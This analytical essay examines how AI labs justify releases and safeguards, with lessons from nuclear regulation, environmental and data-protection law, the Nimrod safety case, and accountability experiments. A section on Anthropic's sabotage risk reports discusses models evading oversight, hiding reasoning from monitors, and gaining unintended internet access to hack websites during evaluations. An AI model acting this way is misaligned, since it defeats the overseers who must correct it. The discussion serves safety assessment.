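| Authority | Anthropic may decide this alone, although it gains commercially | The terms of service | Partly filled |
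| Reversal | Anthropic has said when it would lift the limit | Nothing | Empty |

The second branch wouldn't double the work, because its rows on need and expected effect use much of the same evidence as the first branch. The rows on aim, alternatives, authority and reversal mostly require Anthropic to write down choices it has already made or ought to make. The row on costs requires one new measurement, the false alarm rate of the visible limit.

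A York-style table would improve the row on costs. Anthropic gets whatever safety the limit provides and a commercial advantage. A university researcher whom the classifier wrongly flags loses the help and gets only the same small share of public safety as everyone else. Anthropic would have to notice this distribution before it could defend it, perhaps by offering such researchers vetted access.

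The top-level claim would need support from both branches. If the remaining risk were unacceptable, choosing the best available limit wouldn't justify the release, and Anthropic would have to hold the model back. If the risk were acceptable but a milder limit would also keep it acceptable, the release could be justified even though this limit might not be.

A lab could decide first and fill in the second branch, about alternatives, afterwards. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision, and this branch could easily end up doing the same. Even then, it would give critics specific statements to dispute.

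### Anthropic's numbered claims on misalignment

Anthropic has been moving towards safety cases in its reports on misaligned models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was practice for obligations the company expected to face under its policy. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 made numbered claims about the company's prior expectations, its assessment of the model's alignment, and the model's inability to undermine that assessment. The February risk report used the same claims.

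In August, Anthropic reorganised the argument around the parts of the total risk. It covered Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2 as of 15 July, and made eight main claims, which Mowshowitz goes through one by one:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to get around Anthropic's oversight without leaving signs.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
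3. Severe misalignment that is unknown and affects the model's behaviour broadly is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe misalignment that is unknown and appears only in particular contexts is low.
5. Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. It would be somewhat likely to prevent such harm from the kind in claim 3.
7. The eight ways Anthropic considers for a model to cause catastrophe are sufficient for the analysis.
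8. The risk from misalignment that someone creates deliberately is low.

For each kind of misalignment in claims 2 to 4, Anthropic treats the risk as a product of three quantities:

Risk = (probability that it occurs) × (expected harm if it does) × (share of the harm that Anthropic fails to prevent)

Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity, which is true but useful only to someone who can estimate the quantities. Other readers can at least use it to see which quantity each claim is about. For example, claim 3 is about a probability, and claim 5 is about the share of harm that gets through.

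The structure also makes it easy to find the claim that matters most. Anthropic acknowledges that if claim 1 is false, many of the others fail too, because they rely on the company noticing misbehaviour. A shared weakness like this can make it much more likely that every safeguard fails. Suppose three safeguards would each miss a misaligned model 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance that the model can hide from all of them at once, all three miss it about 5% of the time, roughly 50 times as often.

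Mowshowitz uses the numbered claims much as a formal reviewer would. He agrees that claim 1 is probably true for now. But he points out that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that Anthropic didn't notice until events at OpenAI led it to look back. This is a defeater for the argument that Anthropic would catch a misbehaving model. Anthropic also disclosed that training had accidentally rewarded or penalised the private reasoning of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2.7% of episodes. That might teach a model to hide its thinking, which would undermine monitors that read its reasoning.

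He also found that the conclusion conflicts with claim 8. Anthropic raised its overall rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, but added that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". Claim 8 rates one part of the risk as low, so the total can't be very low. A reader could hardly have caught this conflict in a report without numbered claims. The final rating also didn't follow from the argument, since Anthropic adjusted it afterwards. The adjustment may have been wise, but its size is hard to judge because neither rating has a strict definition.

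The August report comes close to a safety case, but it gives a level of risk without arguing that this level is acceptable. It also treats safeguards as a safety case would. One of the filters in Anthropic's monitoring system cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 but, in two cases, discards most of the real problems. Staff then examine about 50 records a week by hand. If nearly all of those are false alarms, removing the filter would leave them with about 9,000. That is a good reason to have some filter, but a reader would also want to know whether Anthropic considered a looser one that left staff with 500.

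The benefits of Anthropic's work appear in a section outside the numbered claims. Mowshowitz wasn't sure that the section belonged in the report. It wouldn't belong in a pure risk assessment, but it contains Anthropic's main reason for thinking the risk is worth taking.

A ninth claim could have connected the two. For Model 2, the claim might have been that the model's benefits to the company's research justify the low risk of catastrophe from running it, even though Mythos 5 could do much of the same work. The report already contains some relevant evidence. On a test of diagnosing past problems at Anthropic, Model 2 succeeded 62.8% of the time and Mythos 5 50.3%. Anthropic used the result to judge how close its models were to replacing its researchers, but it could also have used it to explain what it gained by running Model 2 instead of Mythos 5.

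## Rules and experience from nuclear power, aviation and other regulated fields

A ninth claim in Anthropic's risk report would be worth adding only if having to write it could change what the company did. AI labs have hardly any record to judge this by. But for decades governments have required nuclear developers, public agencies and aircraft operators to explain their decisions, and some of the results are discouraging.

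### More good than harm

Radiation protection comes closest to making the two questions separate legal steps. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an expert body whose recommendations shape the law in most countries, starts with *justification*, the principle that any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation "should do more good than harm". Next comes *optimisation*, keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable, given economic and social factors. If a patient doesn't need an X-ray, for example, halving the dose doesn't justify taking it. The commission describes both principles on its educational site, ICRPaedia.

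In 1977 the commission's test required a new practice to produce "a positive net benefit", according to Ban (2023), who traces how the wording changed. The current version, from 2007, also covers decisions that reduce exposure. Both versions are weaker than they sound, because a practice only has to be better than nothing. The commission considers the search for the best alternative to be beyond the job of radiation authorities. In the earlier worked example, the strict safeguard would pass this test even when the milder one was the better choice.

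Experts also disagree about what counts as good and harm. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, calls both concepts subjective. ICRP's *Application of the Principle of Justification* (2023) describes a commission task group that was working out what "more good than harm" means in society today.

### One reactor, two assessments

In Britain, a minister must justify each new type of practice before anyone can introduce it. In July 2024, the Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, applied for this justification for the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor, a 470-megawatt design meant for standardised manufacture.

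That same month, the reactor completed the second of three steps in the Generic Design Assessment, according to Truman in *Rolls‑Royce SMR receives positive justification decision*. In this separate, voluntary process, regulators examine whether a design could meet British standards for safety, security and environmental protection. So the regulators had almost finished the second step of checking Rolls-Royce's design when the trade body formally asked whether Britain should have the reactor. The third step was still under way in spring 2026.

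Official guidance advises developers to apply for justification as early as they can, before spending much money. The environment secretary approved Rolls-Royce's small reactor on 13 March 2026, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation application register* (2013). By then, the government had awarded the company's reactor business a grant of up to £210 million (in 2021), made it the preferred bidder for Britain's first small reactors and announced a site in Wales. Refusing approval would have meant abandoning the government's own project.

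In *The Secretary of State's decision as Justifying Authority on the Regulatory Justification*, the government weighs the reactor's benefits against its harms. It expects the reactor to provide low-carbon electricity, a more secure energy supply, and up to 3,000 skilled jobs on site at the peak of construction. It also expects the most exposed members of the public to receive less than 0.3 millisieverts of radiation a year from it, compared with the 2.6 that the average person in Britain already receives, mostly from natural sources. A large nuclear accident could cost tens of billions of pounds, but the government considers the risk low.

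The weighing is less convincing on money. The government says it can't yet determine the precise cost of the reactor's electricity, but still concludes that the economic and social benefits outweigh the public funding. It leaves the detailed check on value for money to a later decision.

The document mentions alternatives, but they don't affect the result. The government acknowledges that full-size reactors would probably have lower lifetime emissions, but says the difference doesn't materially reduce the small reactor's benefit. That answer is sufficient because the test requires only that the reactor do more good than harm. A reader choosing between the two would also want to know their costs and construction times.

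The public had little opportunity to object to the decision itself. Officials held a consultation in late 2025 and received 50 responses, 40 of them from individuals. The officials asked whether the practice was new, whether they had defined it suitably, and whether the application contained enough information. They did not ask whether the reactor's benefits outweighed its harms. The government had expected to hold a second consultation on its proposed decision, but cancelled it because it thought the evidence was already clear.

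### The gas meter

A requirement to justify decisions can't affect many of them if the answer is always yes. The UK government's *Justification Application Centre Register* (2014), which officials kept updating until 2024, has 26 entries:

| Outcome | Entries |
|---|---|
| Already an existing practice, so no new justification needed | 7 |
| Not an existing practice | 4 |
| Justified | 4 |
| Not justified | 1 |
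| Withdrawn | 7 |
| No decision recorded | 3 |

Ministers therefore ruled on the merits of only five practices in about 20 years, and refused one. They have never refused a reactor. The rule may have had more effect than the number of refusals suggests, because some applicants may have withdrawn when they expected to lose. The withdrawn applications include proposals to X-ray suspected smugglers and to scan people's bodies for fat and muscle, but the register doesn't record why they were withdrawn.

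The refusal concerned a gas meter. Sentec, a Cambridge company, wanted to measure gas flow with a small radioactive source like those in smoke detectors. Its tests looked promising, the expected doses were within accepted limits, and the meter had no moving parts to wear out.

The Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Justification Decision on an application for the use of an ionising source* (2013) explains why the minister still refused the application. Natural gas contains traces of mercury, which might damage the seal around the source over 20 years or more, and a leak could go unnoticed for a long time. Sentec had supplied theoretical evidence that such damage was unlikely, but no results from physical tests in the relevant conditions.

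Sentec had also cited the advantages of smart meters in general, such as showing customers how much gas they were using. The department replied that a smart meter could provide these however it measured the gas, so Sentec could count only the benefits its own technology added. A reader should make the same correction when an AI lab credits its model with benefits that a competitor's model would also have provided.

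There were two other reasons not to approve the meter. Energy suppliers, not householders, usually choose which meter to install, so people couldn't easily refuse one. And if the minister approved it, few later rules would apply to radioactive sources in homes. The reactor still needed a site licence, planning consent and environmental permits, and the minister could rely on other regulators to catch problems later. An AI model is closer to the gas meter in this respect, especially if anyone can download it.

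The comparison is also a little unfair, because the reactor uses a well-understood technology. But it suggests that the justification step works best when the decision-maker has no stake in the project and the applicant has to supply the missing evidence. Britain also rejects some practices in advance. The UK government's guide to the rules, *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004*, includes a prohibition on radioactive substances in toys, cosmetics and personal ornaments.

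### Dropping the separate step

The government now plans to simplify justification for reactors. A taskforce led by John Fingleton argued in the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) that the process adds up to two years of work "without any apparent upside". Each application costs the environment department about £750,000 and can cost the developer the same amount. The taskforce said the resulting decisions often consist of high-level summaries of the benefits of nuclear power and boilerplate about the law and reactor designs.

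It also found that the process, created to assess whether a reactor was worth having, had started to duplicate engineering checks on how well it would work. One developer had to provide information on how much its plant would warm the cooling water, which other regulators check later.

The taskforce proposed that a reactor should count as justified once it has planning permission, a site licence, or a pass at the second stage of the design assessment. The Rolls-Royce reactor would have met the third condition in July 2024, the month its application for justification was submitted, so the assessment of its design would also have settled whether it should be built.

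That sounds like the confusion this kind of rule is meant to prevent, but the taskforce has a reasonable defence. The government had already decided, as national policy, that Britain needs nuclear power, and repeating the argument for every similar reactor is unlikely to produce a different answer. The US, Canada, France and Japan don't have a separate justification process. In its March 2026 response, the government chose a narrower reform. It would seek one early decision covering all light water reactors, which include the Rolls-Royce design, and would consider legislation if this didn't go far enough.

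Making one decision for a whole family seems better than inferring the answer from a design assessment whose assessors never considered the question. An AI lab could similarly justify screening for prompt injection once, rather than for every model, and save its effort for measures that reasonable people might reject. It would then need to reopen the decision when circumstances changed. Under the European directive behind Britain's rules, governments must consider reviewing an old practice when important new evidence appears about its effects or about other techniques.

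### The option of doing nothing

US environmental law requires more consideration of alternatives than radiation protection rules do. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), a federal agency must publish a detailed statement before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment. Since a 2023 amendment, the law has expressly required this statement to set out the action's purpose and need, along with a reasonable range of alternatives, including taking no action. The agency must also analyse any environmental harm that inaction would cause.

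An agency can still avoid considering alternatives by defining its purpose narrowly. In the 1990s the city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam a creek to supply water to itself and a neighbouring water district. The Army Corps of Engineers defined the purpose as supplying both from a single source, which ruled out separate sources before anyone had studied them. In *Simmons v. US Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), a federal appeals court rejected this definition and warned against "a purpose so slender" that it excludes the alternatives.

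A lab could do the same. If Anthropic had defined its purpose as launching Fable 5 in early June with strong biology safeguards, a two-month delay wouldn't have counted as an alternative. A delay would have been an obvious alternative if the purpose was to give people a useful model without helping attackers make weapons.

NEPA allows an agency to describe a better option in detail and then reject it. The Supreme Court said in 1989 that the law prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The law may still help, since officials may find a better option harder to ignore if they have to write it down. Energy Secretary James Watkins told Congress in 1992, "Thank God for NEPA". He credited the process with helping him resist pressure to choose the wrong technology for making tritium, an ingredient of nuclear weapons.

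One official's gratitude is weak evidence about a law that covers thousands of decisions a year. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that little information existed on the costs and benefits of NEPA reviews. The time and paperwork they require are easier to see than the benefits. Full environmental impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took an average of about four and a half years, and many ran to hundreds of pages. Agencies had good reason to write so much, because opponents could sue over anything they left out.

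The government has since loosened the rules. The 2023 amendments set page limits and deadlines. In 2025 the White House withdrew the central regulations that told agencies how to apply the law, leaving them with their own procedures. The same year, the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies' choices about what to study. The law still requires agencies to consider alternatives, but an agency that does this badly is now less likely to lose in court.

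An AI lab could probably fit the useful part of a NEPA review on one page. It could name its purpose, two or three realistic alternatives and the effect of doing nothing, without writing the hundreds of pages that American agencies produced partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

### Necessity and proportionality in data protection

Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to assess their plans before using personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, the risks to people, and the measures that will reduce those risks. The organisation must also assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, much as a court would when judging a restriction on someone's rights. An organisation that can't sufficiently reduce a high risk must consult the regulator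 before going ahead.

A system can fail the necessity test however well it works. A school in Skellefteå, Sweden, used facial recognition for three weeks to register the attendance of 22 pupils. In 2019 the Swedish regulator fined the school board 200,000 kronor, about €20,000. The regulator found that the school could have taken attendance in ways that intruded less on the pupils, and that the board hadn't assessed the risks adequately.

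South Wales Police wrote an assessment of its live facial recognition, which scanned crowds for wanted people. The assessment assumed an answer to the most important question, which was whether the force was infringing the right to privacy. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that the force was infringing it, and that the assessment was deficient because it had assumed otherwise. The force later revised its policies and resumed using the technology.

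A case involving a chatbot ended similarly. In October 2023 the UK's data protection regulator provisionally found that Snap had failed to properly assess the privacy risks of My AI, the chatbot in its Snapchat app. Snap wrote a more thorough assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024. The chatbot stayed available throughout. The investigation clearly improved the assessment and probably some of the protections, but Snap had decided to launch long before.

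These cases can't show how seriously most organisations take the test. Regulators and courts mainly see assessments that someone has complained about, and organisations don't have to publish the rest. A company that dropped a bad idea while filling in the form would leave no public trace. But in all three cases the organisation was already using the technology when an outsider examined its reasons, and a regulator told only the school that it shouldn't have used the technology at all.

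### The Nimrod safety case

A required format does the most harm when people complete it, believe it, and become less careful as a result. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The fire most likely started when leaking fuel reached a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no fire protection.

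BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before the accident, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his October 2009 report. He believed that a careful one would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

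He traced the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. The people writing the safety case were therefore documenting what they thought they already knew. They rated a fuel leak of this kind as improbable, although the fleet was recording dozens of fuel leaks a year.

Haddon-Cave also found that BAE had presented its part of the work as finished while leaving about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and that it hadn't told its customer these figures. The ministry's team and QinetiQ failed to notice. A safety case is supposed to let a reviewer find where an argument fails, but that works only if the reviewer is looking for flaws.

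Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", so that their writers would start by looking for danger. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand, in proportion to the risk, and written mostly by the people who operate the equipment instead of outside consultants. The new name addresses the cause he had identified, because someone who has to write a risk case for an aircraft can't begin by assuming that there isn't much risk.

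### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem is in safety cases themselves as well as in how they are carried out. In a 2011 paper on their use in regulation, she argued that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. She argued that engineers would do better to try to show that the system is unsafe. She also found surprisingly little evidence that safety cases worked better than other approaches to regulation.

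Her preferred examples include SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that began after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. It relies on strict design requirements, objective evidence that each submarine meets them, and frequent audits. The navy hasn't lost a submarine certified under the programme. That is an impressive record, but it is much easier to write detailed requirements for submarines of a similar design than for AI models whose abilities change every few months.

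Defenders of safety cases accept much of the criticism. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 requires authors to search for defeaters, and Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to start by assuming that the system is unsafe. These changes should help with unintentional bias, but they would probably do less to stop an author from knowingly omitting that 40% of the hazards are still open.

Defenders can point out that checking a product against detailed rules doesn't prevent disasters either. The US certified the Boeing 737 MAX this way, and Boeing employees performed many of the checks. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Like the Nimrod's safety case, the checks depended heavily on people whose employer wanted a particular answer.

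North Sea oil is probably the strongest example in favour of safety cases. After an explosion and fires killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988, a public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator in British waters write a safety case. No platform there has had an accident on that scale since. But Britain also gave offshore safety to a new regulator and changed many technical rules at about the same time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the safety cases.

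The dispute is hard to settle because neither side has a good comparison group. Settling it would require many similar systems, some with safety cases and the rest using another method. Haddon-Cave's complaint is still current. In 2025 the British nuclear taskforce recommended that safety cases go back to being documents for the operator's own use, "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval".

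An AI lab that writes its safety case during launch week would be in much the same position as the Nimrod's engineers. Its staff have tested the model for months, many of them use it every day, and the company has set a launch date. Whoever writes the safety case could very easily assume that the model is safe anyway.

### Europe and California

The EU has gone further than California in asking AI companies for reasons. Companies can voluntarily use its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

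Companies that sign this chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models. One part of the report, called "reasons for proceeding", has to contain:

- a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the company decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders contributed

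Under the second item, if OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were sufficient, it would also have to describe what would make them insufficient. Most of the labs' published explanations left out this kind of description. The third item would require more than the one sentence in Astra's system card on who decided.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, protects whistleblowers, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer must describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but it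 doesn't have to give its reasons for a particular release.

| Question | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The model's intended uses | The model's intended uses |
| Need | None | None |
| Expected effect | The risk that remains after safeguards | A summary of the catastrophic risk assessment |
| Alternatives | None | None |
| Costs and who bears them | Systemic risks | Catastrophic risks |
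| Authority | How the company decided, and whether outsiders contributed | How the company governs itself internally |
| Reversal | When the justification would stop holding | What would trigger an update to the framework |

Both sets of rules are about the danger of releasing a model, so they barely cover decisions to restrict one. Neither would have required Anthropic to explain why it needed a limit on AI-development help or why it hid the limit from users. A company could also comply fully without saying what good its model would do, or whether a later or narrower release would have been better.

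The public will see less of the European answers than of the Californian ones. The full reports go to the AI Office, and companies have to publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Confidentiality may make the reports more candid, since a company can describe a weakness without revealing it to attackers. But it also prevents outsiders from telling whether companies are writing real reasons or boilerplate, so it is especially important that the AI Office reads the reports carefully.

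### Letting the government decide

Some members of the US Congress want to take the final decision away from the companies. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast models' abilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act doesn't set binding federal safety standards.

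Government approval would answer the question of authority more clearly, because voters can remove a government but not a lab's chief executive. It wouldn't automatically improve the answers to the other questions. A regulator allowed only to block dangerous models would be applying a risk limit, as OpenAI does, and wouldn't have to ask what a model or restriction was for.

A government can have a stake in the answer too. Britain's ministers turned down a small company's gas meter because they weren't confident about a seal, and approved a reactor the state had already helped fund. An American regulator would face similar pressure over models the government wanted for its own use or to stay ahead of China. If a law made the regulator publish its reasons, including the alternatives it rejected, outsiders could at least see whether it had asked a favoured company for the same evidence as everyone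 else.

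## Experiments on people who must justify their decisions

The Nimrod's engineers wrote a safety case for an aircraft they already believed was safe. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested whether people who have to justify a decision make a better one, or only get better at defending it.

### Before or after the decision

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the existing research and concluded that having to explain yourself leads to harder, more self-critical thinking only under rather specific conditions. People must learn that they will have to explain themselves before they form an opinion, and they must not know what their audience thinks. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and how people reached their answer. People who have to justify something they have already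 done tend to look for reasons why it was right.

An experiment Philip Tetlock published in 1983 shows how much it matters when people learn that they must justify a decision. Participants read evidence from a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Everyone read the same material, but those who read the incriminating evidence first were more likely to reach a guilty verdict. This effect disappeared when Tetlock told participants beforehand that they would have to justify their verdict. It remained when he told them only after they had read the evidence, presumably because their first impressions had already shaped how they understood it.

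A document published after a release isn't necessarily a rationalisation, because labs know months ahead that they will publish a system card, and their staff can prepare for its questions while they are still making decisions. But they prepare for the questions they expect. Anthropic's staff knew they would have to report test results for Claude Fable 5, but had much less reason to expect that they would have to explain why the limit on AI-development help was hidden. If someone had needed to write that explanation in May, they might well have noticed how bad it sounded.

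*Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993), a Virginia Tech thesis, summarises Tetlock's findings that people who know their audience's view shift towards it, and may also rationalise earlier decisions more often, while people who don't know it think more carefully. A launch team that writes its safety argument for a chief executive who has already announced a date knows what the reader wants. The team would probably think harder if the first reader were an outsider whose verdict it couldn't predict.

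Professionals can also tailor their arguments to their own colleagues. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about the text of an advertisement. When they had to answer to others, they sometimes emphasised information that their own colleagues would accept over the most accurate information. A safety researcher and a product manager in an AI lab might do the same, and each make a sincere but one-sided case.

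### Judging the reasoning or the result

Responsibility for a bad decision can make it harder to abandon. In an experiment Barry Staw published in 1976, business students chose which of two company divisions should get $10 million for research. After learning how the division had done, they decided how much of another $20 million to give it. When the division had done badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it about $13 million on average, compared with about $9 million when someone else had chosen it. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw's result.

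In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Staw tested ways to stop people from investing further in a failing choice. People invested less if they expected others to judge how they had made their decisions, while those who expected others to judge the results tended to invest more. This finding is convenient for anyone who wants labs to explain their reasoning, since it suggests that explaining a decision makes it easier to change course.

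This may not be true. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues copied the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and did not get the same effects. They then ran a second experiment in which they held people more strongly accountable. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists the replication of the 1992 result as failed.

A simpler remedy is to have someone else make the next decision. In *An empirical test of Staw and Ross prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) tested this remedy in a working organisation because most earlier evidence came from students. They found conditional support for it. A lab could apply this by asking people who hadn't approved a safeguard to decide whether to keep it.

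The evidence on accuracy is also mixed. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that people made better probability judgements when they had to explain their procedure than when they had to answer for the result. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga found a similar advantage in three studies, but only for relatively simple tasks, where each piece of information counts for or against an answer regardless of the others, as high mileage lowers the price of almost any used car. The advantage did not extend to tasks where the meaning of one fact depends on another.

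Many release decisions are of the harder kind. The risk from a model that can find software flaws depends on who can use it, how quickly companies can repair the flaws, and whether a rival already sells a similar model. A lab that considered these factors one at a time could write a tidy explanation and still misjudge how they combine.

*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* is even less encouraging. It reports one experiment with each kind of task, in which participants had to justify a random selection of their judgements. This changed neither their accuracy nor how they reached their answers. It only made them less confident in the judgements they had to justify.

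A ten-month forecasting tournament produced evidence in favour of judging people by their results. The organisers randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. Those who had to answer for either made better forecasts than those who answered for neither. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But answering for their reasoning made forecasters better at sharing what they knew, which improved the forecasts of people who read their explanations.

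That last result supports publishing reasons, because an explanation might help outsiders even if writing it did not help the author. It also suggests asking for both reasons and results. According to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, most accountability systems already combine the two.

AI labs would find it hard to copy the tournament for their most important decisions, because the forecasters got regular feedback and serious accidents are rare. If a lab made ten releases a year, each with a 2% chance of a serious incident, it would wait an average of five years for one. Predictions about routine outcomes would give faster feedback. When a lab adopts a classifier, for example, it could predict how many harmless requests the classifier will block, then publish the actual number three months later. This would show whether the lab tends to underestimate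 the drawbacks of its safeguards, but not whether it was right to adopt them.

### Considering the opposite

Asking people to be fair seems to help less than asking them a specific question. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this on supporters and opponents of the death penalty, who read about one study suggesting that it deters murder and another suggesting that it doesn't. People usually find the study that supports their view more convincing, and may become more certain of that view.

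Lord and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 150 participants. In the first, they told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge, and told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. The request for objectivity made little difference, but the question largely removed the bias. The second experiment looked at how people test their impressions of someone's personality, and considering the opposite again worked better than an instruction to be fair.

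Later researchers got a similar result with experts. They asked people in the car trade to value a used car after hearing someone else suggest a price. The suggested price pulled their estimates towards it, but less if they had first given reasons it might be wrong.

An AI lab could ask the same question about its own evidence. METR criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey to argue that a model couldn't automate research. Before using the survey, Anthropic could have asked whether it would have trusted a survey with the same questions and number of answers if the results had suggested that the model was dangerous. If not, the survey was too weak to support the reassuring conclusion either. Similarly, a lab that keeps a classifier because of one successful jailbreak could ask whether one failed jailbreak would have persuaded it to remove the classifier.

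Edwards and Smith (1996) found in two experiments that people spent longer examining arguments against their existing beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker. A reviewer who already thinks a launch is safe will therefore tend to scrutinize the argument for delay more harshly than the argument for going ahead, even while trying to be thorough. Pairing that reviewer with one who leans towards delay would expose each argument to someone inclined to challenge it.

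Some safety engineers have built this approach into the format. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), from the University of York, describes a method in which people writing a safety case look for ways the system might be unsafe instead of assuming it is safe. Recording defeaters serves a similar purpose. The experiments make both ideas more plausible, but the York engineers illustrate their method with a simple drug infusion pump example, which can't show that people who use the method make better decisions.

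### Drawing arguments and checking them

People can learn to analyse arguments better by drawing them. In 2018 Simon Cullen and colleagues described a 12-week Princeton seminar in which students used software to diagram the reasoning in philosophy papers. On logical reasoning questions from the American law school entrance test, the seminar students improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more than a comparison group. If both groups had started level and their scores followed a bell curve, the average seminar student would have ended up ahead of roughly three-quarters of the comparison group. The seminar students also wrote better essays, according to markers who didn't know who had taken the seminar.

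That is a large gain, but the researchers did not assign students to the seminar at random, so it may have attracted students who were keener to improve. The students also had weekly practice and individual feedback, which an engineer does not get from filling in a safety case template once, during launch week.

Diagrams don't guarantee good reasoning. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two reviewers independently look for faulty reasoning in three real safety cases. The cases covered letting aircraft over Europe fly closer together vertically, storing radioactive waste in Switzerland, and managing all European air traffic as a single system. The reviewers then discussed their findings and agreed on a final list.

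| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| European air traffic | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The two reviewers had only 8 of the 45 faults on the final lists in common, or about 18%. Part of the disagreement seems to come from how they counted, because one faulty step appeared 15 times in the aircraft separation case and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few. But if that step counts as a single fault, the overlap is still only 5 out of 31, or about 16%. A lab that hires one reviewer for its safety case should therefore expect that person to miss many faults.

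Many of the faults involved evidence that didn't support the claim it was cited for. The aircraft separation case included a claim that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but only one of the four supporting statements was about the design's validity. The other three said that various parts of the training had been specified. AI labs can make the same mistake by citing the existence of a safeguard as evidence that it works.

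The argument for the waste store was the most convincing of the three, but it still had faults. A panel of experts had chosen which uncertain scenarios to study. Greenwell and colleagues wanted the argument to list some of the scenarios the panel had rejected, with the reasons, much as Baumer and Silberman want designers to publish the alternatives they abandoned.

The study was small, and two of its three safety cases were preliminary. Greenwell and colleagues tested the reasoning, not the safety of the systems, and they had no ordinary reports for comparison. Faults may be just as common in reports without diagrams, and are probably harder to find there.

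### Whether safety cases work

The most direct attempt to answer this question was a review for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"*. It examined assurance cases, a broader category that covers properties such as security as well as safety. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, lists the seven claims about benefits that the review identified, including that assurance cases cover more than conventional methods alone, organise information better, make responsibilities clearer, and offer an efficient route to certification.

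None of the seven claims is that writing an assurance case leads people to abandon a bad project or choose a better one. The evidence for the claims is also limited. Habli and colleagues point out that the review relied entirely on existing literature and interviews with practitioners, and that the literature contained very little systematic testing. They call the overall evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". Their judgment carries some weight because they work at York, where engineers developed much of the method.

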